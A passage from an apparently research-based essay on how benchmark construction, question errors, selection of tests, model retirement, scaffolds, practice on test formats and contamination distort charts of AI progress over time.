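The audits found many errors. In its July 2025 review, FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI for science, estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading, and it released a smaller set of vetted questions. Phan and colleagues then reported that in their own checks, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

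The most detailed audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Alibaba. They had outside experts examine all 2,500 questions, and compared the official answers with those of several strong models. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions fixed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, which doesn't affect scores, so not all 1,143 revised questions had a wrong official answer.

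Their test results allow a better estimate. Correcting the benchmark raised GPT-5.2's score by about 10 points on all the questions without images, and by 38 points on the ones where the question or answer had changed. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they must be about 26% of the total, and most of the other models' scores imply nearly the same share. That is close to FutureHouse's estimate, although some of the changes were to wording or notation.

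The repaired questions were also relatively easy. GPT-5.2 got 14% of them right before the repair and 52% after it, compared with 43% on the full corrected benchmark. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions and 29% overall. All seven models in the published results did better on the repaired questions than on the whole benchmark, though for Gemini 3 Pro the difference was under one point. We would expect this if many of these questions had passed the filter because of their errors rather than their difficulty. Another possible explanation is that the repair moved some answers towards the answers models tend to give, since Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and repair errors, although human experts made the final decisions.

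The corrections raised all seven scores by similar amounts, between about 8 and 12 points, so the errors had lowered the whole group without changing the gaps between models very much. As models improve, though, the errors will hide more of their progress. If a quarter of the original questions are faulty and models get at most a fifth of those right, even a model that solved every sound question would score no more than 80%. Claude Fable 5's 55.5% would then be much closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

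### Telling a rebound from a real gain

Benchmark builders sometimes select whole tasks, rather than single questions, because models fail them. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Suzgun and colleagues started with BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and selected 23 on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. They named the set BIG-Bench Hard.

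The paper also tested whether models would do better if the examples in the prompt showed step-by-step reasoning. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, averaged 56.6% when the examples gave only answers and beat the average human rater on 5 of the 23 tasks. When the examples included reasoning, it averaged 73.9% and beat the average human rater on 17 tasks.

Regression to the mean can't explain that 17-point jump. Suzgun and colleagues ran the same model on the same tasks both times, after they had chosen the tasks, so any regression would affect both scores. It could explain part of the earlier, smaller gain of about six points, from the best previous results on these tasks, which averaged 50.9%, to Codex's score without step-by-step reasoning, because they chose the tasks based on those previous results.

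But selection probably did make the new prompt look more impressive. Many of the 23 tasks need several steps of reasoning, and models had failed them partly because testers had asked for an immediate answer. Tasks chosen because models fail them will often expose whatever weakness was common at the time, so a method that fixes that weakness produces a larger gain on them than on an ordinary mix of tasks. Goel argues more generally that progress on a filtered benchmark measures improvement at whatever separates the kept questions from the discarded ones.

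The Inverse Scaling Prize, which began in 2022, was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, rather than tasks on which models just score low. Eleven tasks won prizes. One winning task describes a bet and how it turned out, then asks whether taking the bet was a good decision. The right answer depends on the odds, but larger models were more likely to judge by the outcome.

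Many of these trends didn't last. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei and other researchers at Google ran the 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing power as those in the contest. Performance kept getting worse with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again in the largest models, and on one it improved throughout. Luck on individual questions is unlikely to explain the declines, since each task had many questions and the declines appeared across several models. The organizers had looked for declines within a limited range of model sizes, and these often ended just outside that range, so extending the trend to the next generation of models would usually have predicted the wrong direction.

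To separate rebounds from real gains, a benchmark builder can set aside a random sample of the question pool before filtering it, then run every later model on both the sample and the filtered questions. If scores rise on the filtered questions but not on the sample, that suggests the filter caused the rise. Without such a sample, the best starting point for comparison is a fresh run of the models used for filtering.

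The models used to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam scored at most 8.0% when they were run again. That score already includes any lucky gains from a second try, so such gains can't explain the climb to 55.5%. Training on the published questions might explain some of it. Most of the rise is probably a real improvement in answering questions of this kind, but the chart can't show how much of that ability models had gained before 2025, because the filter pushed the earliest scores close to the floor.

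## Does keeping the tests that move exaggerate the pace of progress?

A chart that averages many benchmarks can mislead even if each one is sound, because people choose which tests to keep running. If they prefer tests on which scores rise, the chart will show faster improvement than an average of every test ever built would. Dropping tests that models have mastered may instead make improvement look slower.

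### How selection changes the average

Suppose some measure of AI capability, such as time horizon, doubles three times a year in half of all domains and once a year in the other half. The average is two doublings a year, or a doubling time of six months.

Now suppose there are 100 tests, split evenly between fast and slow domains. Researchers keep each fast-domain test with probability 0.8 and each slow-domain test with probability 0.2, perhaps because scores that never change are less interesting to report. The tests they keep, about 40 fast and 10 slow, average 2.6 doublings a year. If researchers instead retire saturated tests first, the probabilities could be reversed, because models reach the maximum score sooner in fast domains.

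| Rule | Fast tests left | Slow tests left | Average doublings a year | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every test | 50 | 50 | 2.0 | 6.0 months |
| Keep tests that move | 40 | 10 | 2.6 | 4.6 months |
| Apply that rule twice | 32 | 2 | 2.9 | 4.2 months |
| Retire saturated tests first | 10 | 40 | 1.4 | 8.6 months |

AI improves at the same pace in every row, but the third row shows that progress will seem even faster if researchers repeat the selection a few years later.

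The general formula is:

observed average = true average + Cov(g, r) / mean(r)

Here g is the rate of improvement in a test's domain, and r is the probability that researchers keep the test. The covariance, Cov(g, r), is the mean of g × r minus the product of the two means. It is positive when researchers are more likely to keep tests from domains that improve faster. In the second row of the table, the mean of g × r is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/2 = 1.3, and the product of the means is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The covariance is 0.3, and dividing it by the mean retention of 0.5 gives an error of 0.6 doublings a year.

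Discarding most of the tests doesn't by itself bias the average. If researchers kept 5% of the tests in both kinds of domain, the expected average would still be 2, but if they kept 8% of the tests in fast domains and 2% in slow ones, it would be 2.6 again. The effect of selection also depends on how widely rates of improvement vary, and it is small if every domain improves at about the same rate.

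Some of the best figures on this come from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated time horizons from published scores on existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. The time horizon doubled every two to six months on science questions, math contests and programming. For Tesla's software, it doubled about every 20 months.

The slowest series was the only one that didn't come from a benchmark. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case and METR had to use a different method for it. But METR also required each benchmark to have public scores for many leading models, which favors tests that people had chosen to keep running. METR acknowledges that benchmark builders may pick domains where they expect progress soon, in which case it would be "observing only domains with faster progress."

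Suppose half of all useful work improves at three doublings a year, a typical pace for these benchmarks, and half at Tesla's pace. The average is then 1.8 doublings a year, or one every 6.7 months. Someone who had benchmarks only for the faster half would report one every four months.

The error may be much larger in a related field. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines estimates of how fast better algorithms are improving AI. The direction of the error again depends on a covariance, this time between how much data developers use and the unmeasured quality of their algorithms. If developers with better algorithms tend to use less data, the estimate is too high, and a first-pass calculation in the note suggests it could be too high by a factor of about nine. That figure doesn't measure the error in benchmark trends, but it is a reason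 not to assume that selection effects are small.

### How a new test makes steady progress look sudden

The year a test is written also affects the shape of the trend. Suppose the best model's ability rises by one unit a year, from 0 in 2020 to 6 in 2026. Builders write one test in 2022 and another in 2026, each time aiming for the best current model to get half the questions right. Scores on both tests follow the S-shaped curve introduced earlier, with a steepness of 1.

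| Year | Ability | Score on the 2022 test | Score on the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2021 | 1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 2 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 3 | 73% | 4.7% |
| 2024 | 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 2025 | 5 | 95% | 27% |
| 2026 | 6 | 98% | 50% |

On the 2026 test, scores rise by less than 5 points in the first three years and by 45 points in the next three. On the 2022 test, they rise by 61 points and then by 25. Progress therefore appears to speed up on the newer test and slow down on the older one. A backtest tends to show acceleration because its builders match the difficulty to the models available at the end of the period. If the builders had aimed for a launch score of 5% instead of 50%, every earlier model would score below 2%.

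Plotting the logit of each score, ln(s/(1 − s)), turns both columns into straight lines that rise by one unit a year.

However, this works only if the scores are accurate, and low scores on small tests are not. Suppose the 2026 test has 100 questions. The 2020 model would answer an average of 0.25 questions correctly, and it has a 78% chance of getting none right. A score of zero has no finite logit, so the analyst can't use it without adjusting it.

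One option is to leave out models that score zero. The 2020 model then appears on the chart only if it was lucky. If it gets one question right, its estimated logit is −4.6 instead of the true −6, and growth up to 2026 appears to be 0.77 units a year instead of 1. This correction therefore understates the overall pace, even though the raw scores exaggerate the recent speed-up. Another option is to treat a zero as half a right answer, which gives a logit of −5.3. But every model that scores zero then gets the same value, which hides any progress between them.

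More questions would help. With 10,000, the 2020 model would get about 25 right, enough to place its ability to within about 0.2 units.

A logit scale also can't correct for which tasks the builders chose. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes a model that suddenly gains 20 percentage points on FrontierMath's 300 problems. The model may have become much better at math in general, or it may have learned one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems. The essay also suggests that when existing tests can't separate similar models, people will look for tests that can, so tasks may cluster around the difficulty that current models can only just handle. A small gain in ability would then let a model solve many more tasks at once.

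### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about curves like these since 2022, though usually with model size on the horizontal axis instead of the date. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. If abilities do appear this way, nobody can predict them by extending the trend from smaller models.

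Wei and colleagues knew that scoring could produce some of these jumps. On six tasks, small models assigned increasing probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose from a few options.

One of their examples was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood. Its builders had filtered the questions to favor ones GPT-3 got wrong, and no GPT-3 model beat chance. The largest Gopher model, from another developer, beat chance by more than 20 points. The filtering helps explain why GPT-3's scores stayed flat as the models got larger. But the smaller Gopher models also scored near chance, although they had played no part in the filtering. Either they shared GPT-3's weaknesses or the questions were hard for small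 models in general.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of L tokens, gets each token right with probability p, and earns credit only if the whole answer is right. If its errors are independent, its expected score is:

score = p^L

If a five-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right half the time scores 3%. At 70% per token it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. The average number of correct tokens rises steadily, from 2.5 to 3.5 to 4.5.

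"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in performance come from the scoring rule, using two arithmetic tasks and the GPT-3 family. Scoring the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, instead of requiring a perfect answer, turned the jumps into smooth curves. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the original rule. Earlier testers had seen zeros because they had too few questions to detect a very low success rate.

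Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench. These appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and two metrics accounted for more than 92% of them. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only when the model assigns the right option the highest probability. The 92% would mean less if most BIG-Bench results used those two metrics anyway. Changing the metric while keeping the task is a better test. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jumps disappeared when they switched from all-or-nothing multiple-choice scoring to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

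Schaeffer and colleagues also raised a selection problem. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 possible curves. Some would jump by chance, and those are the ones people would notice. They concluded that the known examples of emergent abilities were probably artifacts, but did not claim that language models can't have such abilities.

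Later work found cases that the scoring rule doesn't explain. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, tested them on 12 datasets, and compared the scores with each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The turning point remained when they rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam using the probability assigned to the right answer, a measure with no all-or-nothing threshold.

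A possible reason is that models learn some skills all at once, at a moment that depends partly on luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add long numbers, repeating the training hundreds of times with different random seeds. At many sizes, some models learned to add numbers longer than any they had trained on, others failed, and few landed in between. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. The proportion of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could have seen either a jump or a steady trend.

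They also partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. One group of the resulting models scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The others scored around 25%, the level expected from guessing, or better. Zhao and colleagues argue that learning the format produces the jump on MMLU. In a backtest, an old model's score may therefore understate its knowledge, and neither a logit scale nor a larger test would reveal this.

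Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models with up to 410 million parameters. Some abilities, such as continuing a repeated sequence, appeared abruptly during training, and on average earlier in larger models. The jump came when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. Copying these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump gave that version most of the ability. The models are tiny by current standards, and the tasks are simple.

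Scoring still explains some apparent leaps in much larger models. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports results for 19 models on a new Korean reasoning benchmark. Scores were near zero for models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and rose suddenly above that level. But results from the weaker models accurately predicted the stronger models' performance on every intermediate step, though not on the final answer. The paper suggests that errors build up from step to step, so small improvements in each step eventually produce a large improvement in the final score.

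*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. A row of zeros in a backtest is therefore poor evidence that older models were making no progress. But an analyst who fits one S-shaped curve to every model assumes a smooth underlying trend, and there may not always be one.

### When selection hides progress

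Selection can also make AI progress look slower than it was. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) wrote that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Suppose models were equally bad in two domains in 2020. If they now succeed in one and still fail in the other, they must have improved more slowly in the second. A builder who looks for tasks that current models fail will pick the second domain, so the backtest will show slower progress than the average across both.

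The other half of METR's description, that models may manage the tasks soon, has the opposite effect. Such tasks are likely to come from domains where models are about to improve, so scores after launch could rise faster than average. Together, the two conditions could produce a slow trend before the launch date and a fast one after it, even if AI as a whole improved at a constant rate.

However, models can improve quickly even in domains where they are weak. METR found that time horizons on OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a computer through its screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on the software and reasoning tests but were growing at a similar rate.

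Abilities that models have already mastered also tend to drop out of benchmarks. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a discussion from the research group Epoch AI, describes how models became able to do the easier question-answering and language tasks around the time of GPT-4, after which people had to come up with harder benchmarks. A chart made only from those harder benchmarks leaves out most of what models learned before GPT-4, so it understates how far AI has come and can also make recent progress look like an acceleration.

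Progress beyond the hardest available tasks goes unmeasured, and harder tests are slow and expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models might also saturate the test before it was finished. Some tests last longer, though. According to Epoch AI, GPQA, a set of very hard science questions written in late 2023, took about two years to saturate, even though a new generation of reasoning models arrived in the meantime.

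The argument that this selection understates progress is stronger for the total amount of progress than for its speed. Leaving out abilities that models have already mastered shortens the record, but it changes the doubling time only if progress in the missing part was faster or slower.

### Which effect is larger?

To find out, researchers would need a list of benchmarks compiled as they were published, including those later abandoned. They would then run the same old and new models on every benchmark to measure g, and record which benchmarks had stayed in use. With those results, they could calculate the covariance between g and retention directly.

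Nobody seems to have published such a dataset. The closest is probably the collection by Ott and colleagues, but only about 17% of its benchmarks had enough results to draw a curve. Suppose those benchmarks averaged 2.6 doublings a year and the rest could have averaged anything from 1 to 3. The overall average could then be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.9 doublings a year, or one doubling every 4 to 9 months. Without more results from the rest, we can't tell whether progress on the 17% was faster or slower than average.

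Newer collections have more complete scores but cover fewer tests. Epoch AI's capability index uses 59 benchmarks from 2023 onwards and gives results for 264 models, according to its *Included benchmarks*. These data could show how rates of progress differ among the included benchmarks, but not how they compare with rates on the excluded ones.

Ho and colleagues tested for a related kind of selection. They divided benchmarks into those that AI companies had optimized their models for and those they hadn't, and estimated the models' abilities from each group. The estimates from the optimized group were only 0.12 units higher, about two months of progress, and random divisions often gave differences nearly as large. This is some evidence that companies' favorite benchmarks don't greatly exaggerate their models' abilities. But the analysis compares levels of ability, not rates of improvement,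 and it can't include benchmarks that never entered the dataset.

For work in general, benchmarks seem more likely to exaggerate the pace of progress than to understate it. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to train models on similar tasks by trial and error. We would therefore expect faster progress on work that has benchmarks. For software, math and science questions, the possible error is smaller, because METR's doubling times for these tests all fall between about two and six months, and the average of any selection would fall within that range. We are least certain about work that the benchmarks barely cover, such as nursing and management, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

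## Are older models tested fairly on newer benchmarks?

A backtest can mislead even if its tasks are a fair sample, because running an old model today differs from testing it at its release. The model may no longer be available, and the prompts and tools may suit newer models better. Newer models may also have been trained on similar tasks or on the test questions themselves.

### Old image classifiers on rebuilt tests

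The most reassuring evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled pictures that researchers had used for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photos uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels. They then ran classifiers from a decade of research on 10,000 new ImageNet pictures and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures. The table lists some of these classifiers from weakest to strongest.

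| Test | Classifier | Original score | New score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every classifier scored lower on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed. A straight line predicted the new scores well:

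CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × original score − 72.7

ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × original score − 20.2

Both slopes are greater than 1, so each point gained on the original test came with a gain of more than one point on the new test.

Recht and colleagues concluded that scores dropped because the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures they had collected, classifiers got almost exactly their original ImageNet scores. If the drop had come from researchers tuning their classifiers on the same test pictures for years, later classifiers should have lost the most, since they had more of this tuning behind them, but they lost the least.

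The S-shaped link between ability and score explains part of the smaller drop, because the original tests left the best classifiers little room to improve. On the logit scale, which corrects for this, the gain from AlexNet to PNASNet is about 9% smaller on the new pictures than on the old ones, and the gain from cuda-convnet to the best CIFAR-10 classifier is about 13% smaller. There may have been a little overfitting, but either version of each test would show much the same progress over time.

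This comparison was unusually fair because the classifiers learned from training pictures supplied with the benchmark and all gave their answers in the same format. Recht and colleagues could also download most of the models or retrain them from public code. Comparisons of language models mostly lack these advantages.

### Models that nobody can rerun

Many language models run only on their developer's servers, and developers withdraw them to make room for new ones. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company shut down the original GPT-3 in January 2024 and the first version of GPT-4 in March 2026. It scheduled shutdowns for davinci-002, METR's substitute for GPT-3, in September 2026, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1 and a later version of GPT-4 in October. As of mid-November, OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. OpenAI promises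 at least six months' notice for generally available models, although it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access after a shutdown.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations*. By early December 2026, the company had retired every Claude model from before October 2025. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Opus 3, one of the retired models, remains available to paying users and, on request, to developers, but it does not promise the same for other models.

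The retired models still exist. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. It said the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies, and hopes to make past models public again at some point.

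Google shut down its Gemini 2.0 Flash models in June 2026. For some other models, it sends requests to a successor. Since October 2026, for example, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A tester who overlooks this will plot the newer model's score at the older model's release date, which raises an early point and flattens the trend. On December 1, Google announced further deprecations and automatic routing involving Gemini 2.5, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

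Biomedical papers give an idea of how quickly models disappear. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical abstracts. In 42% of cases, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. Models can also disappear much faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of its fifteen models disappeared in two waves in June and July 2026, the second a month after the study's main measurements.

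Withdrawing models removes points from a chart, but not at random. Companies withdraw closed models, while anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, and the most capable models have mostly been closed. The missing points can therefore make the trend steeper or flatter, whereas random removal would, on average, only make it less certain.

Suppose the frontier time horizon doubles every six months for three years, or six doublings in total. If the only model still available from the start of that period is an open one that was a year behind the frontier, the trend line will start two doublings too low and show eight doublings in three years, or one every 4.5 months. Saving the old models' answers can't prevent this, because a new benchmark has new questions.

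### Prompts and tools made for newer models

An old model that still runs may fail a test because of its format. GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text. Such a model may not treat a question with four lettered options as a request for the right letter. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base models, describes a base model that continued with "C", a wrong answer, and then explained why C was wrong, as a textbook might. A scoring program that reads only the first letter would mark this as a mistake.

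The cloze format suits these models better. The tester leaves out the lettered list and takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. According to *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, GPT-3's developers introduced this format because the model did much better with it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which presents a family of open models, used both formats on most of its multiple-choice tests and kept each model's better score. A backtest that uses only lettered options will lower the older models' scores and make the trend steeper.

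Researchers can also underrate the older model when they want to show that a newer one is better. In 2025, Goel, Nikhil Chandak and Ameya Prabhu rechecked seven papers that had found that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, improved models' reasoning. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), they found that the papers had significantly underreported how well the models did before this training. The same source describes a similar problem outside language models, found in a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the standard methods got worse results than they should have.

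An agent's benchmark score can depend heavily on its scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports programming scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model, scores 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. Opus 4.5's better score represents 44 points of progress over the older model's worst score, but only 24 over its best.

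These numbers suggest that older models need more help from the scaffold. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long software projects, gives some support for this. Its strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 31.3% in one scaffold and 32.2% in another, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10 points between the two. Most models did better in the scaffold that gives each tool clearly named inputs, but two did better in the other, which expects several commands at once in a fixed structure.

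Newer models can depend on the scaffold too. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds across five recent models on a test for AI assistants, after predicting that the more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice. On the harder questions, however, the most capable Claude model gained the most from a more structured scaffold. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8 in the researchers' own scaffold and 71.3 in one from Anthropic. The comparison covered only ten scenarios, but the difference is large. A shared scaffold can therefore lower the newest model's score and flatten the trend, though the 2020 models are the most likely to fail completely.

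Tool formats also change quickly. Between the May and September 2026 versions of its Antigravity agent, Google renamed the tool for writing files and replaced full rewrites with edits to chosen lines. Testers also can't always reuse the settings from an old experiment on newer models. For example, Anthropic's newer models reject requests to change how random their answers are.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that testers who want to compare models use the same or an equivalent scaffold for every model. Choosing the best scaffold for each one compares complete agent systems instead. On a historical chart, this second approach can also understate how much AI improved in practice. A 2022 model given the best scaffold of 2026 may do things that nobody could get it to do in 2022, which raises the early points on the chart. The chart may still be a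 better record of the models' potential.

### Practice on the kind of task

Newer models have often practiced the kind of task in a benchmark, even if they have never seen its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters. They tested 56 open base models on MMLU and GSM8K, and compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding question-and-answer material to the training data. To separate this from the effect of training larger models on more text, they fitted the following equation:

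score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used in training, c is the level of log C below which models score no better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all 56 models the same extra training before testing them again. For MMLU, the training used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math examples. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' remaining advantage was small and no longer statistically significant. Measured by the best score at each level of computing power, the apparent improvement since November 2023 was about six times smaller after the extra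 training.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, giving the extra training to only some of the older models produced a gap much like the one between old and new models. The second changed the format of the questions. On HellaSwag and on ARC (a set of school science questions), newer models had no clear advantage in the cloze format, which has no lettered options, but a large gap appeared when the same questions had them. On MMLU, which normally uses lettered options, the gap disappeared in the cloze format. The newer models were evidently better at answering multiple-choice questions, but the results don't clearly show that they had more knowledge.

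Before the extra training, Pythia, a family of older open models, scored no better than chance on either test at any size. Afterwards, its scores rose with computing power in the same way as those of the newer Qwen 1.5 family. Across the older models, the computing power at which MMLU scores first rose above chance fell from about 10²² operations to 6 × 10²⁰, roughly one-seventeenth as much.

In a backtest, practice raises later models' scores relative to earlier ones, which steepens the trend. But we shouldn't conclude that most progress on MMLU was an illusion, because the experiment compared models trained with equal computing power, while a chart by release date also includes gains from using more. The experiment tested only models with at most 70 billion parameters, and none were closed frontier models.

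### Is learning the task a real gain?

A model that has learned to do a kind of task has arguably become more capable, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this training as cheating. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which left runners better prepared. The organizers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up.

The reply is stronger for some tasks than for others. Few people need an AI that is good at choosing between lettered options, so getting better at that has little value outside tests. But many programmers use the command line every day. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) presents 1,535 tasks for training agents to do command-line work, which benchmarks like Terminal-Bench also measure. A model that becomes more reliable at this work is more useful, even if its developers had the benchmark in mind.

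The training may add ability or bring out what was already there. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved problems that the base model could also solve with enough attempts. The training made success more frequent, but the range of problems the models could solve didn't grow and often shrank. This helps a user who wants an answer on the first try, but it also means that the base model's score on one attempt understated what it could do. The result comes from models available in early 2025, and longer training may produce different results.

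A chart meant to show what people could do with each model when it came out should therefore include the gain from practice, but one meant to show underlying knowledge or reasoning should compare models that have had equal preparation. Even on the first kind of chart, the gain from learning a format can happen only once. The newer models in the 2024 experiment gained little from the extra training, presumably because they had already had most of the benefit.

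Equal preparation is also becoming harder to arrange. OpenAI used to let customers train its models further on their own data. It closed this service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Outside researchers can still apply the correction to open-weight models, but they will no longer be able to apply it to most of OpenAI's past frontier models.

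### Test questions in the training data

Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination. Models that finished training before the benchmark existed can't benefit, so contamination raises only the scores of later models and makes the trend over time steeper.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the effect with GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems designed to match GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from AI, aiming for the same mix of difficulty as the originals. A second group solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. The team then chose problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

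GSM1k is a very close copy of GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A separate group solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k was no harder for people and may have been slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, each scored about the same on both tests, but this is fairly weak evidence because such early models solve few problems of this kind.

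Some later models did clearly worse on GSM1k, the copy, than on the original benchmark, by up to 8 percentage points. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems also tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorized some of it. But even the most affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still answered more than half of GSM1k correctly.

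The frontier models showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them before. They point to Mistral Large, the only model in its family without a drop, because the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Removing contamination would therefore barely change a chart of frontier models on GSM8K, but a chart of small open models might exaggerate progress by several points.

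*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found signs of the same problem on harder math. It retested small models that had received extra reinforcement learning. Two of them, II-Thought and FastCurl, improved on the 2024 AIME competition, but most of the gain didn't carry over to the 2025 problems. Developers can overfit to a test without training on its questions, for example by choosing the version of a model that happens to score best on it.

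Removing test questions from training data also takes more than searching for exact copies. *BAITBENCH* (2026) summarizes research showing that such searches can miss paraphrased questions, and that questions can enter training data through other datasets based on the benchmark. Some developers now check more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* compares its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This kind of check addresses leaked questions, but models that trained on similar tasks still have an advantage.

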